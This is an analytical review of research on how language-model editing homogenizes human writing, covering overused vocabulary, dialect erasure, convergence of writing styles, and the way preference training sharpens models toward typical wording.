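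Whether adding such a word normalizes a text depends on what the text is compared with. An editor who changes "these results show" to "these results underscore" replaces a common verb with a rarer one. The change makes the sentence less typical of biomedical abstracts from 2022 but more typical of the output of models that favor "underscore". As more people publish model-edited text, writing in the field becomes more like that output, and a word that was at first typical only of models becomes ordinary.

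The abstracts alone don't show whether the extra words came from editing or from models writing whole passages, and some authors may have picked them up from their reading. Astronomers' disclosures link the words more closely to editing. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, analyzed 207,111 papers and found 392 whose authors disclosed using a model. Nearly all of those authors said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. Their papers used a set of 38 marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate, but used neutral words such as "galaxy" at no more than 1.2 times the normal rate. Some authors may have understated how much a model wrote, but it would take a lot of understatement to explain a difference that large.

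The pattern extends beyond science. Fengming Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. By 2024, the use of 56 words that language models overuse had risen about 14% above its earlier trend, twice the largest rise among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words. The rise was about 29% relative to matched comparison words on the sites where people edited their answers least, and there was no rise on the sites where they edited most. Liu couldn't observe who had used a model, so people on the most heavily edited sites may have edited the words out or may have used models less.

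Words that models overuse can be extremely rare in comparable human writing. In the English lists of *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), "emphasize" occurs 16 times in the human texts and 5,180 times in the model texts. Other words near the top of the lists include "revitalize", "introspective" and "streamline". None of these is an obvious choice for an editor replacing rare words with common ones.

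### The favored words change

Saad and Ting found that the rate of "delve" in model-assisted astronomy papers fell after mid-2024, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Across all the marker words, the rate in assisted papers fell from 3.5 times the normal level in 2023 to 1.5 times in 2026. Baumler and colleagues had people revise model-written drafts to match their own style. "Delve" didn't appear in any of the texts, but words such as "exploring" and "guiding" appeared 20 to 50 times in the model drafts and at most once in what participants wrote unaided. Participants seldom removed the words associated with models when they revised.

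Saad and Ting attribute the fading to authors who learned to avoid the telltale words. Another explanation is that newer models use different ones, and evidence from Korean supports it. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared abstracts written by models from different years. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, used *giyeohada* ("contribute") in 77% of its abstracts and *tamguhada* ("explore") in 33%. Two 2026 models used the words in that group in only 1% to 6% of theirs, and favored others such as *sisahada* ("suggest"). No human author had revised these abstracts, so the change must have come from the models. The same shift appeared in published Korean abstracts, where the words that had become more common in 2024 were less common by 2026.

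Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found that vocabulary changed sharply between some generations of models. They had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, condense 4,000 scientific abstracts into key points and rewrite the abstracts from those points. They trained detectors to recognize each model's rewrites. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4. In general, the more the vocabularies of two models differed, the worse a detector trained on one did at recognizing the other.

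In a smaller sample from the same study, with 40 rewrites per model, GPT-5 used forms of "show" less often than the original in 14 rewrites, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 15. "Findings" became more frequent in 13 of GPT-5's rewrites and 14 of Llama 4 Maverick's. GPT-5 also used "significant" and related words less often in 14 rewrites, although Llama 3 had added "significant" when it rewrote other texts in Huang's experiment. The difference may come from the texts, since scientists already use "significant" often. The models wrote these abstracts from lists of key points, which changes a text much more than editing does, so the counts don't show what the models would do if asked to polish the originals.

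GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.4 in 2026 may therefore have edited a writer's similar drafts toward two different vocabularies. Under the simple hypothesis, both models would have edited them toward frequent English words, a set that changes slowly.

### Dialect and other marked choices

Word counts can't detect the loss of a form like "needs washed", so tests of dialect have to use whole phrases. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities that six models assigned to standard and African American English continuations of the same text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Over the whole test, all six favored the standard versions, and the effect was strongest for grammatical features of the dialect.

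The normalization hypothesis would predict this, but the experiment tested how models continue a text, not how they edit one. In an edit, "Imma" would already be in the draft, so the model would be more likely to keep it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes another experiment, closer to editing, in which researchers in 2023 asked models to translate African American English into mainstream American English and the reverse. The models routinely failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the African American English text. Translating into mainstream English required them to remove the dialect, but they should still have kept the meaning.

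Van Nuenen leaves dialect and nonstandard registers to future research. His stories include some informal speech, and Gemini removed "gonna" from the actuary's story, but he didn't count how often the models kept such forms. Kenny and Prinzl followed individual coinages or metaphors through translation, but none of the editing and rewriting experiments described here followed them from draft to edit. Nor did any of these experiments compare the frequency of each removed word with that of its replacement.

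The results may also become outdated quickly. Within four months of van Nuenen's experiment, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The newest model in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Meta's Muse-Glimmer from August 2026, used vocabulary so different from its predecessors' that a detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of its rewrites.

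## Do different writers end up sounding alike?

When a model rewrites many people's drafts, the rewrites usually differ less from one another than the drafts did, at least in how varied their vocabulary is. But the size of the effect depends on the model, the request and the kind of text, and in a few tests the differences grew. It is harder to say how far published writing has converged, because nobody can reliably tell which texts a model has edited.

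### Rewriting stories and abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues ran the most extensive tests in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), and *Nature Human Behaviour* published their results in August 2026. In one experiment, they used 1,000 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit and 1,000 computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, all from before ChatGPT's release. Three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, rewrote every text. One request was simply to rephrase the text. Another was to rewrite it "using the best syntax and grammar, and other revisions that are necessary", which resembles a light edit but gives the model more freedom.

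The researchers gave each text a complexity score by averaging five features. Four concern vocabulary, including the type-token ratio and the number of words that occur only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. If writers converge in complexity, the variance of these scores should fall. The table gives the change in variance for each model and request.

| Model and request | Reddit stories | arXiv abstracts |
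|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −31% | −22% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −25% | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −16% | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −24% | −18% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −50% | −29% |
| Llama 3, grammar | −24% | +23% |

The variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve cases, according to Levene's test. Sourati and colleagues give the range of significant reductions as 21% to 50%, although Gemini's 18% was significant too. Of the two exceptions, Gemini's 16% fall for rephrased stories could be chance. The other was a rise in variance when Llama 3 worked on the grammar of the abstracts. This rise was just short of significance on Levene's test (p = 0.066), but it was reliable when the researchers estimated the ratio of the two variances by resampling the texts. Llama 3 therefore probably made the abstracts less alike when asked to fix their grammar, even though it made them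 more alike when asked to rephrase them.

The study's supplement covers more requests and more kinds of text, with less uniform results. Gemini's rephrasing cut the variance of speeches in the US Congress by 58%, while GPT-3.5's rephrasing left the variance of student essays unchanged. When GPT-3.5 made Facebook posts plainer, more natural or more readable, their variance rose by 12% to 15%. These changes were also significant under Levene's test. Because variance gives a few extreme texts more weight than Levene's test does, this may mean that most posts moved closer together while a few ended up further out. The researchers describe the loss of variety as insensitive to the exact prompt, which fits the Reddit stories but not the Facebook posts.

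A complexity score also leaves out much of what makes writers sound different, such as contractions, punctuation and tone. Because the type-token ratio depends on length, a model could reduce the variance just by making the texts more equal in length. Van Nuenen's study lends some support to the finding, since it used newer models and 58 features and also found that most features varied less after rewriting. Human copy editors who all followed one style guide would probably make texts more alike too, but Sourati's team didn't test any.

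Sourati's team concluded from embeddings that the rewrites kept the original meaning, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that even grammar edits changed it.

### Guessing who wrote a text

If models remove the habits that distinguish people, inferring facts about an author from a text should become harder. Sourati and colleagues tested this with classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into groups. They trained the classifiers on original texts by people with known traits, then compared how well the classifiers did on other originals and on the models' rewrites of them. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of a classifier's predictions that are right with the share of each group's members it finds.

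| Trait | Originals | Rewrites | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 35.1 | 26.0 | 24.4 |
| Political party | 66.4 | 59.1 | 49.0 |
| Gender | 69.4 | 62.3 | 49.5 |
| Moral values | 64.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 |
| Personality | 65.8 | 60.2 | 51.4 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 60.3 | 54.1 |

The classifiers' scores fell by about six points on average, which removed most of their advantage over guessing for age and about a third of it for gender. The one exception among the moral values was how much an author valued caring for others, where the score rose slightly, from 61.9 to 64.8.

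The classifiers also erred more in some directions than in others. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, they more often labeled writers as older, male and Democratic. The shift was large for party (d = 1.35) and age (1.09) and small for gender (0.37). They also more often labeled writers as less extraverted, less empathetic and more concerned with morality. Sourati and colleagues infer that the models push writing toward the style of older, male, politically liberal people.

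A classifier's mistakes can't establish that much. The age, gender and party classifiers were trained only on speeches by 710 members of Congress who served between 1873 and 2017. The label "Democrat" therefore covers politicians a century apart who sometimes had little in common besides the party name. Most of the women who have served in Congress did so in recent decades, so the classifiers may have learned to associate old-fashioned or formal speech with men. If so, they would be more likely to attribute a speech to a man after a language model made it more formal.

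A lower score doesn't prove that the differences between groups have disappeared, either. Suppose younger writers say "gonna" and older writers say "going to", and a model changes these to "planning to" and "intending to". The groups still differ, but a classifier trained on the originals couldn't use the new phrases to tell them apart. Sourati's team didn't train a new classifier on the rewrites, which would have shown whether the differences survived in another form.

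In the original speeches, men used fewer negative emotion words than women (d = −0.25), and the difference mostly disappeared after the models rewrote the speeches (−0.09). Some of the other losses were very small. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, gives the link between pronouns and extraversion as an example of one that the models weakened. That correlation was already tiny and only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, though this was enough to make it no longer statistically significant by the conventional threshold. The stronger correlation between negative emotion words and neuroticism remained, at 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

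### Has published writing converged since ChatGPT?

Sourati and colleagues also looked for convergence in texts that people had posted online. They calculated the variance of complexity scores for each month in about 318,000 Reddit stories and 80,000 arXiv abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024, and about 380,000 articles from Patch, an American local news site, from January 2018 to November 2023. Then they fitted this equation to each series:

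variance = a + b × Time + c × Onset + d × Post

Time runs from the start of the series. Onset is 0 before ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, and 1 afterward. Post is the time since the launch. So b is the trend before the launch, c is any immediate jump and d is the change in the trend.

They also ran a Granger test to check whether past values of the share of texts that looked AI-written improved predictions of the variance, compared with predictions based only on the variance's own past values.

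| Texts | Trend before launch | Jump at launch | Trend after launch | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | Not significant | Falling faster | p = 0.036 |
| Reddit stories | Not significant | Not significant | Falling | p = 0.002 |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling | p = 0.114 |

The variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's launch, as one would expect if people were using models to write or edit. The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike before then, but their variance fell nearly three times as fast afterward. This suggests that models contributed, although other things also changed in computer science at the end of 2022.

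The Granger tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Sourati's team estimated AI use with Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. It is accurate on benchmarks, but nobody has tested it systematically on texts that people wrote and models then polished, so we can learn little about editing from the flagged share. ChatGPT wasn't yet available for 59 of the 83 months in the Reddit and arXiv series, so changes in the flagged share during those months were probably mostly detector error.

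The result for Patch is weak evidence in either direction. The test used 20 months of past values from a 71-month series and left only eight degrees of freedom, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Sourati and colleagues suggest that newsroom standards may have protected the articles from convergence, which is odd because they had chosen Patch partly for being less regulated than larger outlets.

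In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) looked at news more widely and found little sign of convergence. They took random samples of online articles from 20 English-speaking countries, about 33,000 from 2018 and 29,000 from 2024, and removed grammatical words such as "the". They measured lexical diversity in three ways and counted words that models overuse, using a list from Kobak's study of biomedical abstracts. To see how much the scores vary by chance, they split each year's sample in half and compared the halves.

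| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Difference between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio in a moving 50-word window | 0.8801 | 0.8812 | +0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas index (lower means more diverse) | 0.01469 | 0.01482 | +0.00013 | 0.00016 |
| MTLD | 214 | 255 | +40 | 5 |
| Words that models overuse | 0.230% | 0.347% | +0.117 points | 0.016 points |

Two of the diversity measures hardly changed, and the third, MTLD, rose. Words associated with language models became about 50% more common. Fitterer and colleagues suggest that writing assistants may have encouraged people to avoid repeating words, which would raise MTLD. That fits van Nuenen's experiment, in which MTLD also rose.

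These results don't contradict Sourati's. Fitterer and colleagues defined homogenization as a fall in lexical diversity within articles, but each article can become more varied while the journalists come to sound more alike. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that their measures can detect convergence. A better test would be to check whether these articles' scores varied less from one another in 2024 than in 2018.

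### Second-language writers and dialect speakers

A model will change your text less if its usual style is close to how you already write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. All of them wrote in English, which isn't the first language of most Indians. They wrote short texts about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half the participants in each country wrote without AI. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-4o, each up to ten words long, which they could accept by pressing a key.

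The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts within each group also became more similar to one another. The significance tests overstate the strength of this evidence because they treat every pair of texts as independent, when each text belongs to about 30 pairs. But a second method also showed Indian and American writing becoming more alike. Agarwal and colleagues trained one classifier to tell Indian from American authors in the unassisted texts and another in the assisted ones. Accuracy fell from 90.6% on the unassisted texts to 83.5% on the assisted ones. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the drop, because each classifier learned from the same kind of text it sorted.

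For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, and always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%. An email asking for leave doesn't mention favorite foods or festivals, so the convergence probably wasn't limited to subject matter. The sample was small, though, with 53 unassisted and 65 assisted emails.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the suggestions had simply corrected the Indian writers' grammar. Errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, so correction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Indian writers' unassisted texts had a lower type-token ratio than the Americans'. Suggestions raised it to about the American level and left the Americans' ratio unchanged.

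The clearest losses were in detail. One Indian participant, writing alone about Diwali, mentioned worshiping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and worshiping cows. Another, writing with GPT-4o's suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". These are different people, so the comparison doesn't show what either would have written otherwise. But GPT-4o's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and always pizza or sushi for a food. It offered Indian suggestions once the writer had typed enough Indian context.

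Autocomplete differs from editing because it offers suggestions before the writer has decided what to say, while an editor receives a finished draft that already includes details like the goddess and the lamps. On average, GPT-4o wrote about 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' assisted texts and 42% in the Americans', so these texts were closer to joint compositions than edited drafts. The experiment shows that a shared model can make writers more alike, but we can't use its figures to estimate how much editing would.

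There is evidence about how models treat particular dialect forms, but no comparable test of whether dialect speakers' writing converges. African American English uses an unchanging "be" for habitual actions, so "He be walking to school" means that he regularly walks there. An editor who changed this to "He is walking to school" would remove the dialect and change the meaning from a habit to something happening now. If a model did this for everyone who used the form, their writing would become more like that of people who speak other dialects.

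Getting a model to write in African American English doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* reviews research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognize their dialect and when they imitated it. In another study it describes, speakers of the dialect liked chatbots less as the chatbots used more of its features. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found corrections of the dialect hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used it.

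### Whose style do the edits resemble?

Agarwal and colleagues believe that GPT-4o pulled Indian writers toward American style. To test this, they compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. Suggestions made the Indian texts more similar to unassisted American ones (d = 0.22) and, to a lesser extent, the American texts more similar to unassisted Indian ones (d = 0.12). Both effects are small and may partly come from a loss of individual detail, since a text with fewer peculiarities will resemble almost any other text more closely. The larger shift among Indian writers is still evidence of a pull toward American style, especially given the pizza and Christmas suggestions.

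Word counts measure the changes more directly than guesses about authors do. Sourati and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 rephrased student essays and Facebook posts, swear words and conversational markers such as "yeah" and "um" became much rarer. Pronouns became less frequent in the essays and in rephrased speeches from Congress, but more frequent in the Facebook posts. This may be because people often leave out "I" on Facebook, as in "Going to the beach tomorrow", and a model writing full sentences would put it back.

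This looks more like movement toward a register than toward the style of any group of people. Polished published prose has few swear words and no "um", and it includes most of the pronouns that a Facebook user might omit. Older members of Congress may happen to speak more like that than younger ones do, which would explain the classifiers' mistakes even if the model doesn't write like an older man. But standard edited English is closer to some people's usual writing than to others'. Someone who says "he be walking" would have more of their writing changed than someone whose school taught them to write standard English.

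### What happens if writers and models keep adapting to each other?

A single edit changes a text and need not change the writer. Over time, though, people may pick up a model's habits, and developers may train new models on what those people write. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of this process. It represents each writer's style, and the language model's, as a probability distribution over features such as words and constructions. At each step a writer's style changes as follows:

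new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

Here α is how quickly the writer adapts and λ is how strongly they conform to the model. A writer with λ = 0 ignores the model, and one with λ = 1 eventually writes exactly like it.

Suppose that writer A prefers to use contractions in 20% of the places where one is possible, writer B prefers 80%, and the model starts at 10%. Both writers have λ = 0.5. The table shows the results of the equations for different kinds of model.

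| Kind of model | Writer A | Writer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Shared and fixed | 15% | 45% | 30 points |
| Shared and retrained on both writers' texts | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Partly personalized | 27.5% | 72.5% | 45 points |
| Fully personalized | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

A fixed, shared model halves the gap between the two writers and makes both more formal. Retraining the model on their texts moves it to their average of 50%, so A becomes less formal than before, but the gap stays at 30 points. In general, if every writer conforms to the same degree, λ, a shared model multiplies every gap by 1 − λ, whether or not developers retrain it.

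A personalized model learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. If ρ is the share of new training that comes from the user's own texts, the gap shrinks by a different factor:

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

In the partly personalized case in the table, ρ is two-thirds. When ρ is 1, the model ends up writing like its user, so the user loses nothing by conforming to it.

In Thejaswi's equations, variety falls and then levels off, because each writer keeps some pull toward a preferred style that never changes. This conflicts with a common fear, shared by Sourati and colleagues, that training on model-influenced text will reduce variety more and more. Variety also leveled off in every one of Thejaswi's simulations, which used 100 writers and ten abstract features. The simulated writers became somewhat more alike with a retrained model than with a fixed one, but they differed in how strongly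 they conformed, and the measure of diversity also depended on where the group's average ended up. Personalization made a bigger difference, with final diversity about three times as high under full personalization as under none.

The leveling off depends on preferences staying fixed, but they may change. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in unscripted podcast conversation after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief chat with a bot led participants to use its words, and they kept using them after an unrelated task. If people come to prefer the model's wording, their preferred styles would become more alike, and the gap could keep shrinking. However, picking up a few words is a much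 smaller change than adopting a whole style.

Nobody has estimated λ from real writers, so the equations can't predict how much convergence to expect. It is also unclear how well the "shared" case applies when people use different companies' products. It may apply fairly well, because the three companies' models in van Nuenen's experiment all changed the stories in the same direction.

Thejaswi and colleagues then let each writer choose λ. Conforming makes a text easier to read, which has a value b. Departing from one's preferred style has a cost c, and being distinguishable from other writers has a value θ. When everyone has the same values and b is more than twice θ, self-interested writers choose

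λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

while the level that would be best for the group as a whole is

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose a level of two-thirds, though everyone would be better off at one-half. They conform too much because each ignores that moving toward the model's style removes some of the contrast that made others distinctive, including those who never use the model. Diversity would be 2.25 times as high at one-half as at two-thirds, a ratio that Thejaswi and colleagues call the price of monoculture. If nobody cares about being distinctive (θ = 0), the two levels are the same and the convergence is just useful standardization.

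## Does training on human preferences make the pull stronger?

Training on human preferences usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. There is less evidence that it makes the model's edits more conventional, because most of the research concerns stories, summaries and answers that models write from scratch. Other parts of a model's development could have the same effect. Van Nuenen tested finished commercial models, so he couldn't tell whether the changes he found came from pretraining data, instruction tuning, preference training or the companies' default settings.

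### Pretraining data and decoding

A base model is one that has had only pretraining. If most of its training texts are in standard English, it will give "needs washing" a higher probability than "needs washed" before any rater has seen its output. Later training can strengthen or weaken such a tendency. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The base model produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version produced none in about 9,200. Four dashes are too few to establish much, but the tuning clearly didn't give this model the strong tendency to use dashes that van Nuenen found in three commercial models.

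Decoding is the step in which software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Its main setting is the temperature, T, which changes a token's probability P as follows:

P_T ∝ P^(1/T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the software rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.7 to 0.84. A low temperature could therefore make edits more conventional without any change to the model.

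Van Nuenen had the models rewrite 50 stories at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. For each model, the pattern of changes across his 13 features was almost the same at every temperature, with correlations above 0.96. This is good evidence that temperature doesn't determine the direction of the changes, but weaker evidence about their size, because the correlation would be just as high if a temperature of 0 doubled every change.

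Temperature can matter more when a model continues a text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode came close to human style on one measure at a temperature of 1, but was second to last at 0. Raising the temperature doesn't always work, though. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the tuned Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, and it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Changing the temperature didn't solve this, because output quality fell sharply.

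### Learning from examples

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on prompts paired with good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. For editing, an example would contain a draft, an instruction and an edited version. If the examples for "polish this" are mostly heavy rewrites, the model will learn to rewrite heavily when asked to polish, even if no rater ever expressed a preference for heavy rewrites.

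Developers often have other models write the replies, which can give the examples a uniform style. *SCAR* (2024) found that replies by GPT-3.5 tended to share a structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while replies by many people varied more. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 consistently suggested standard ones such as merge sort, whereas people sometimes suggested unusual ones such as StoogeSort.

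Stories written by language models have a character called Elias far more often than chance would suggest, and these stories often include a lighthouse too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. A phrase that models overuse when editing could have a similar origin.

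### Trading reward against distance

In preference optimization, raters compare replies and developers train the model toward the preferred ones, often after training a separate reward model to predict the ratings. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that if the only goal were a high reward, always giving one top-scoring reply would be optimal, even if other replies scored equally well.

Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it was before this stage. The objective is to maximize

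E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is its reward and E is the average over prompts and replies. The model in training is π, and the reference model is π_ref. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The number β is the price of moving. The best solution is

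π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) / β]

Each reply's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution but trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

When β is small, this formula can turn a modest majority preference into near certainty. Developers usually assume that the share of raters who prefer reply A to reply B is

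1 / (1 + exp[−(r_A − r_B)])

Suppose 70% of raters prefer "go out" to "go gallivanting", which makes the difference in reward 0.85. If the reference model gives the two phrases equal probability and β is 0.1, the value Lanchantin's team used, the best solution gives "go out" a probability above 99.9%. The 30% of raters who preferred "go gallivanting" have almost no influence on the result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites research in which training on a single reward made majority preferences dominate in this way.

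### The typicality argument

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a general bias toward familiar wording. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They represent the bias by splitting the reward into three parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

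The first part is how useful the reply really is. The second rewards replies that the reference model finds probable, and α is the strength of the bias. The last is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp[r_true(x, y) / β] × exp[(α / β) × ln π_ref(y | x)]

The noise has dropped out because it is the same for every reply to a prompt. Since exp(c × ln p) is the same as p^c, the remaining terms simplify to

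π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp[r_true(x, y) / β]

If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the reference probabilities matter. Preference training then raises these to the power 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters have the bias. For two equally useful words that start at 0.7 and 0.3, the results are:

| α/β | Exponent | Likelier word | Other word |
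|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

An exponent of 2 affects these two words the same way as a temperature of 0.5, but the effect is now part of the model. As the exponent grows, the model gives the most typical reply nearly every time, which researchers call mode collapse. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a coffee joke gave the same pun each time, about a coffee that got mugged.

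### How strong is the bias?

Zhang's team estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Then they checked whether the reply that a base model assigned a higher probability was also the one people rated more helpful.

The reply with the higher probability under the base model usually won. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. A reply's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When the researchers included all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

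However, correctness isn't the only thing that makes a reply helpful. A more probable reply may also be clearer or better organized, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased toward the familiar. The estimates of this bias therefore probably include some preference for real quality.

The same researchers also tested five smaller base models on four sets of preference judgments. The models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, which is consistent with a bias. However, GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the sets, so the results from that set don't directly show what people prefer.

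The estimate of 0.57 also has to be rescaled before it goes into the exponent, because the derivation uses the log probability of the whole reply and the estimate uses the average per token. In a reply of 200 tokens, changing one word moves the average only 1/200 as much as it moves the total, so the equivalent α is about 0.003. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 1.03, and the probability of the more likely word rises only from 0.70 to 0.705. In a ten-token reply, the exponent is 1.57 and the probability rises to 0.79. By this rough calculation, typicality bias could matter a lot for a one-line joke and very little for any single word in an edited page. However, a conspicuous phrase could affect raters' judgment more than its share of the tokens suggests.

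### Would sharpening change an edit?

When a model writes freely, the most likely wording is usually conventional, but when it edits, the most likely wording may be what is already in the draft. In that case, raising the probabilities to a higher power would make the model more likely to keep the writer's wording.

A sharper model would be more likely to copy a draft exactly. In the introduction's example, the model had a 61% chance of copying every token of a 500-token draft. If there is one alternative at each point and the exponent is 2, that chance rises to 99.95%.

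The argument predicts normalization only if the reference model already favors a change or if raters reward something other than what is probable given the draft. The table shows the formulas' results for "gallivanting" in invented cases where the only alternative is "go out".

| What raters reward | Chance of keeping "gallivanting" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that is probable given the draft (α/β = 1) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
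| The same, but the reference model favors a change | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Wording that is probable without the draft (α/β = 1) | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Visible changes, which 55% of raters prefer (β = 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.55 |

In the third case, "go out" is 100 times as likely as "go gallivanting" when the model hasn't seen the draft. Zhang's derivation doesn't cover this case, because it uses the same probabilities for what the reference model would write and for what raters find typical. The difference hardly matters when the model is writing a joke, but when it is editing, a rater who finds "gallivanting" odd may still find it odd after reading the draft. The HelpSteer data can't settle whether this happens, because Zhang's team calculated the probabilities given the prompt.

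In the fourth case, raters prefer visible changes, regardless of how typical the wording is. A rater who sees a draft come back unchanged may feel that the model has done nothing, even if the draft needed no changes. Even a slight preference of this kind cuts the chance of keeping the word almost in half. It would encourage heavy editing in general, but wouldn't by itself determine whether the new words are more common.

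Finished models change drafts substantially when they edit. Abdulhai and colleagues found that even when asked for minimal edits, models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the student drafts. The expert feedback given to the models in the main comparison may account for some of this. But if this is typical, either the models already tended to rewrite before preference training, or preference training taught them to.

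### Comparing models before and after training

The early comparisons used OpenAI's GPT-3. Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote with the base model and with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions using human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) recounts that the essays written with InstructGPT were less diverse in content. But InstructGPT had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which of them reduced the diversity.

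Kirk and colleagues examined the two stages separately. In summarization, reinforcement learning from human feedback made the summaries less varied, both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts. But they found no meaningful difference in diversity when the model followed general instructions. Summarizing is closer to editing than most of the tasks in this research, because the model works from somebody else's text.

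Those studies compared models' outputs with each other, but Reinhart and colleagues compared them with human writing in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025). They gave versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o the first 500 words of human-written texts and had them write the next 500. The instruction-tuned models differed more from the human writers than the base models did. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the tuned models in this study used present participial clauses (as in "she left, slamming the door") two to five times as often as people, and nominalizations such as "realization" 1.5 to 2 times as often.

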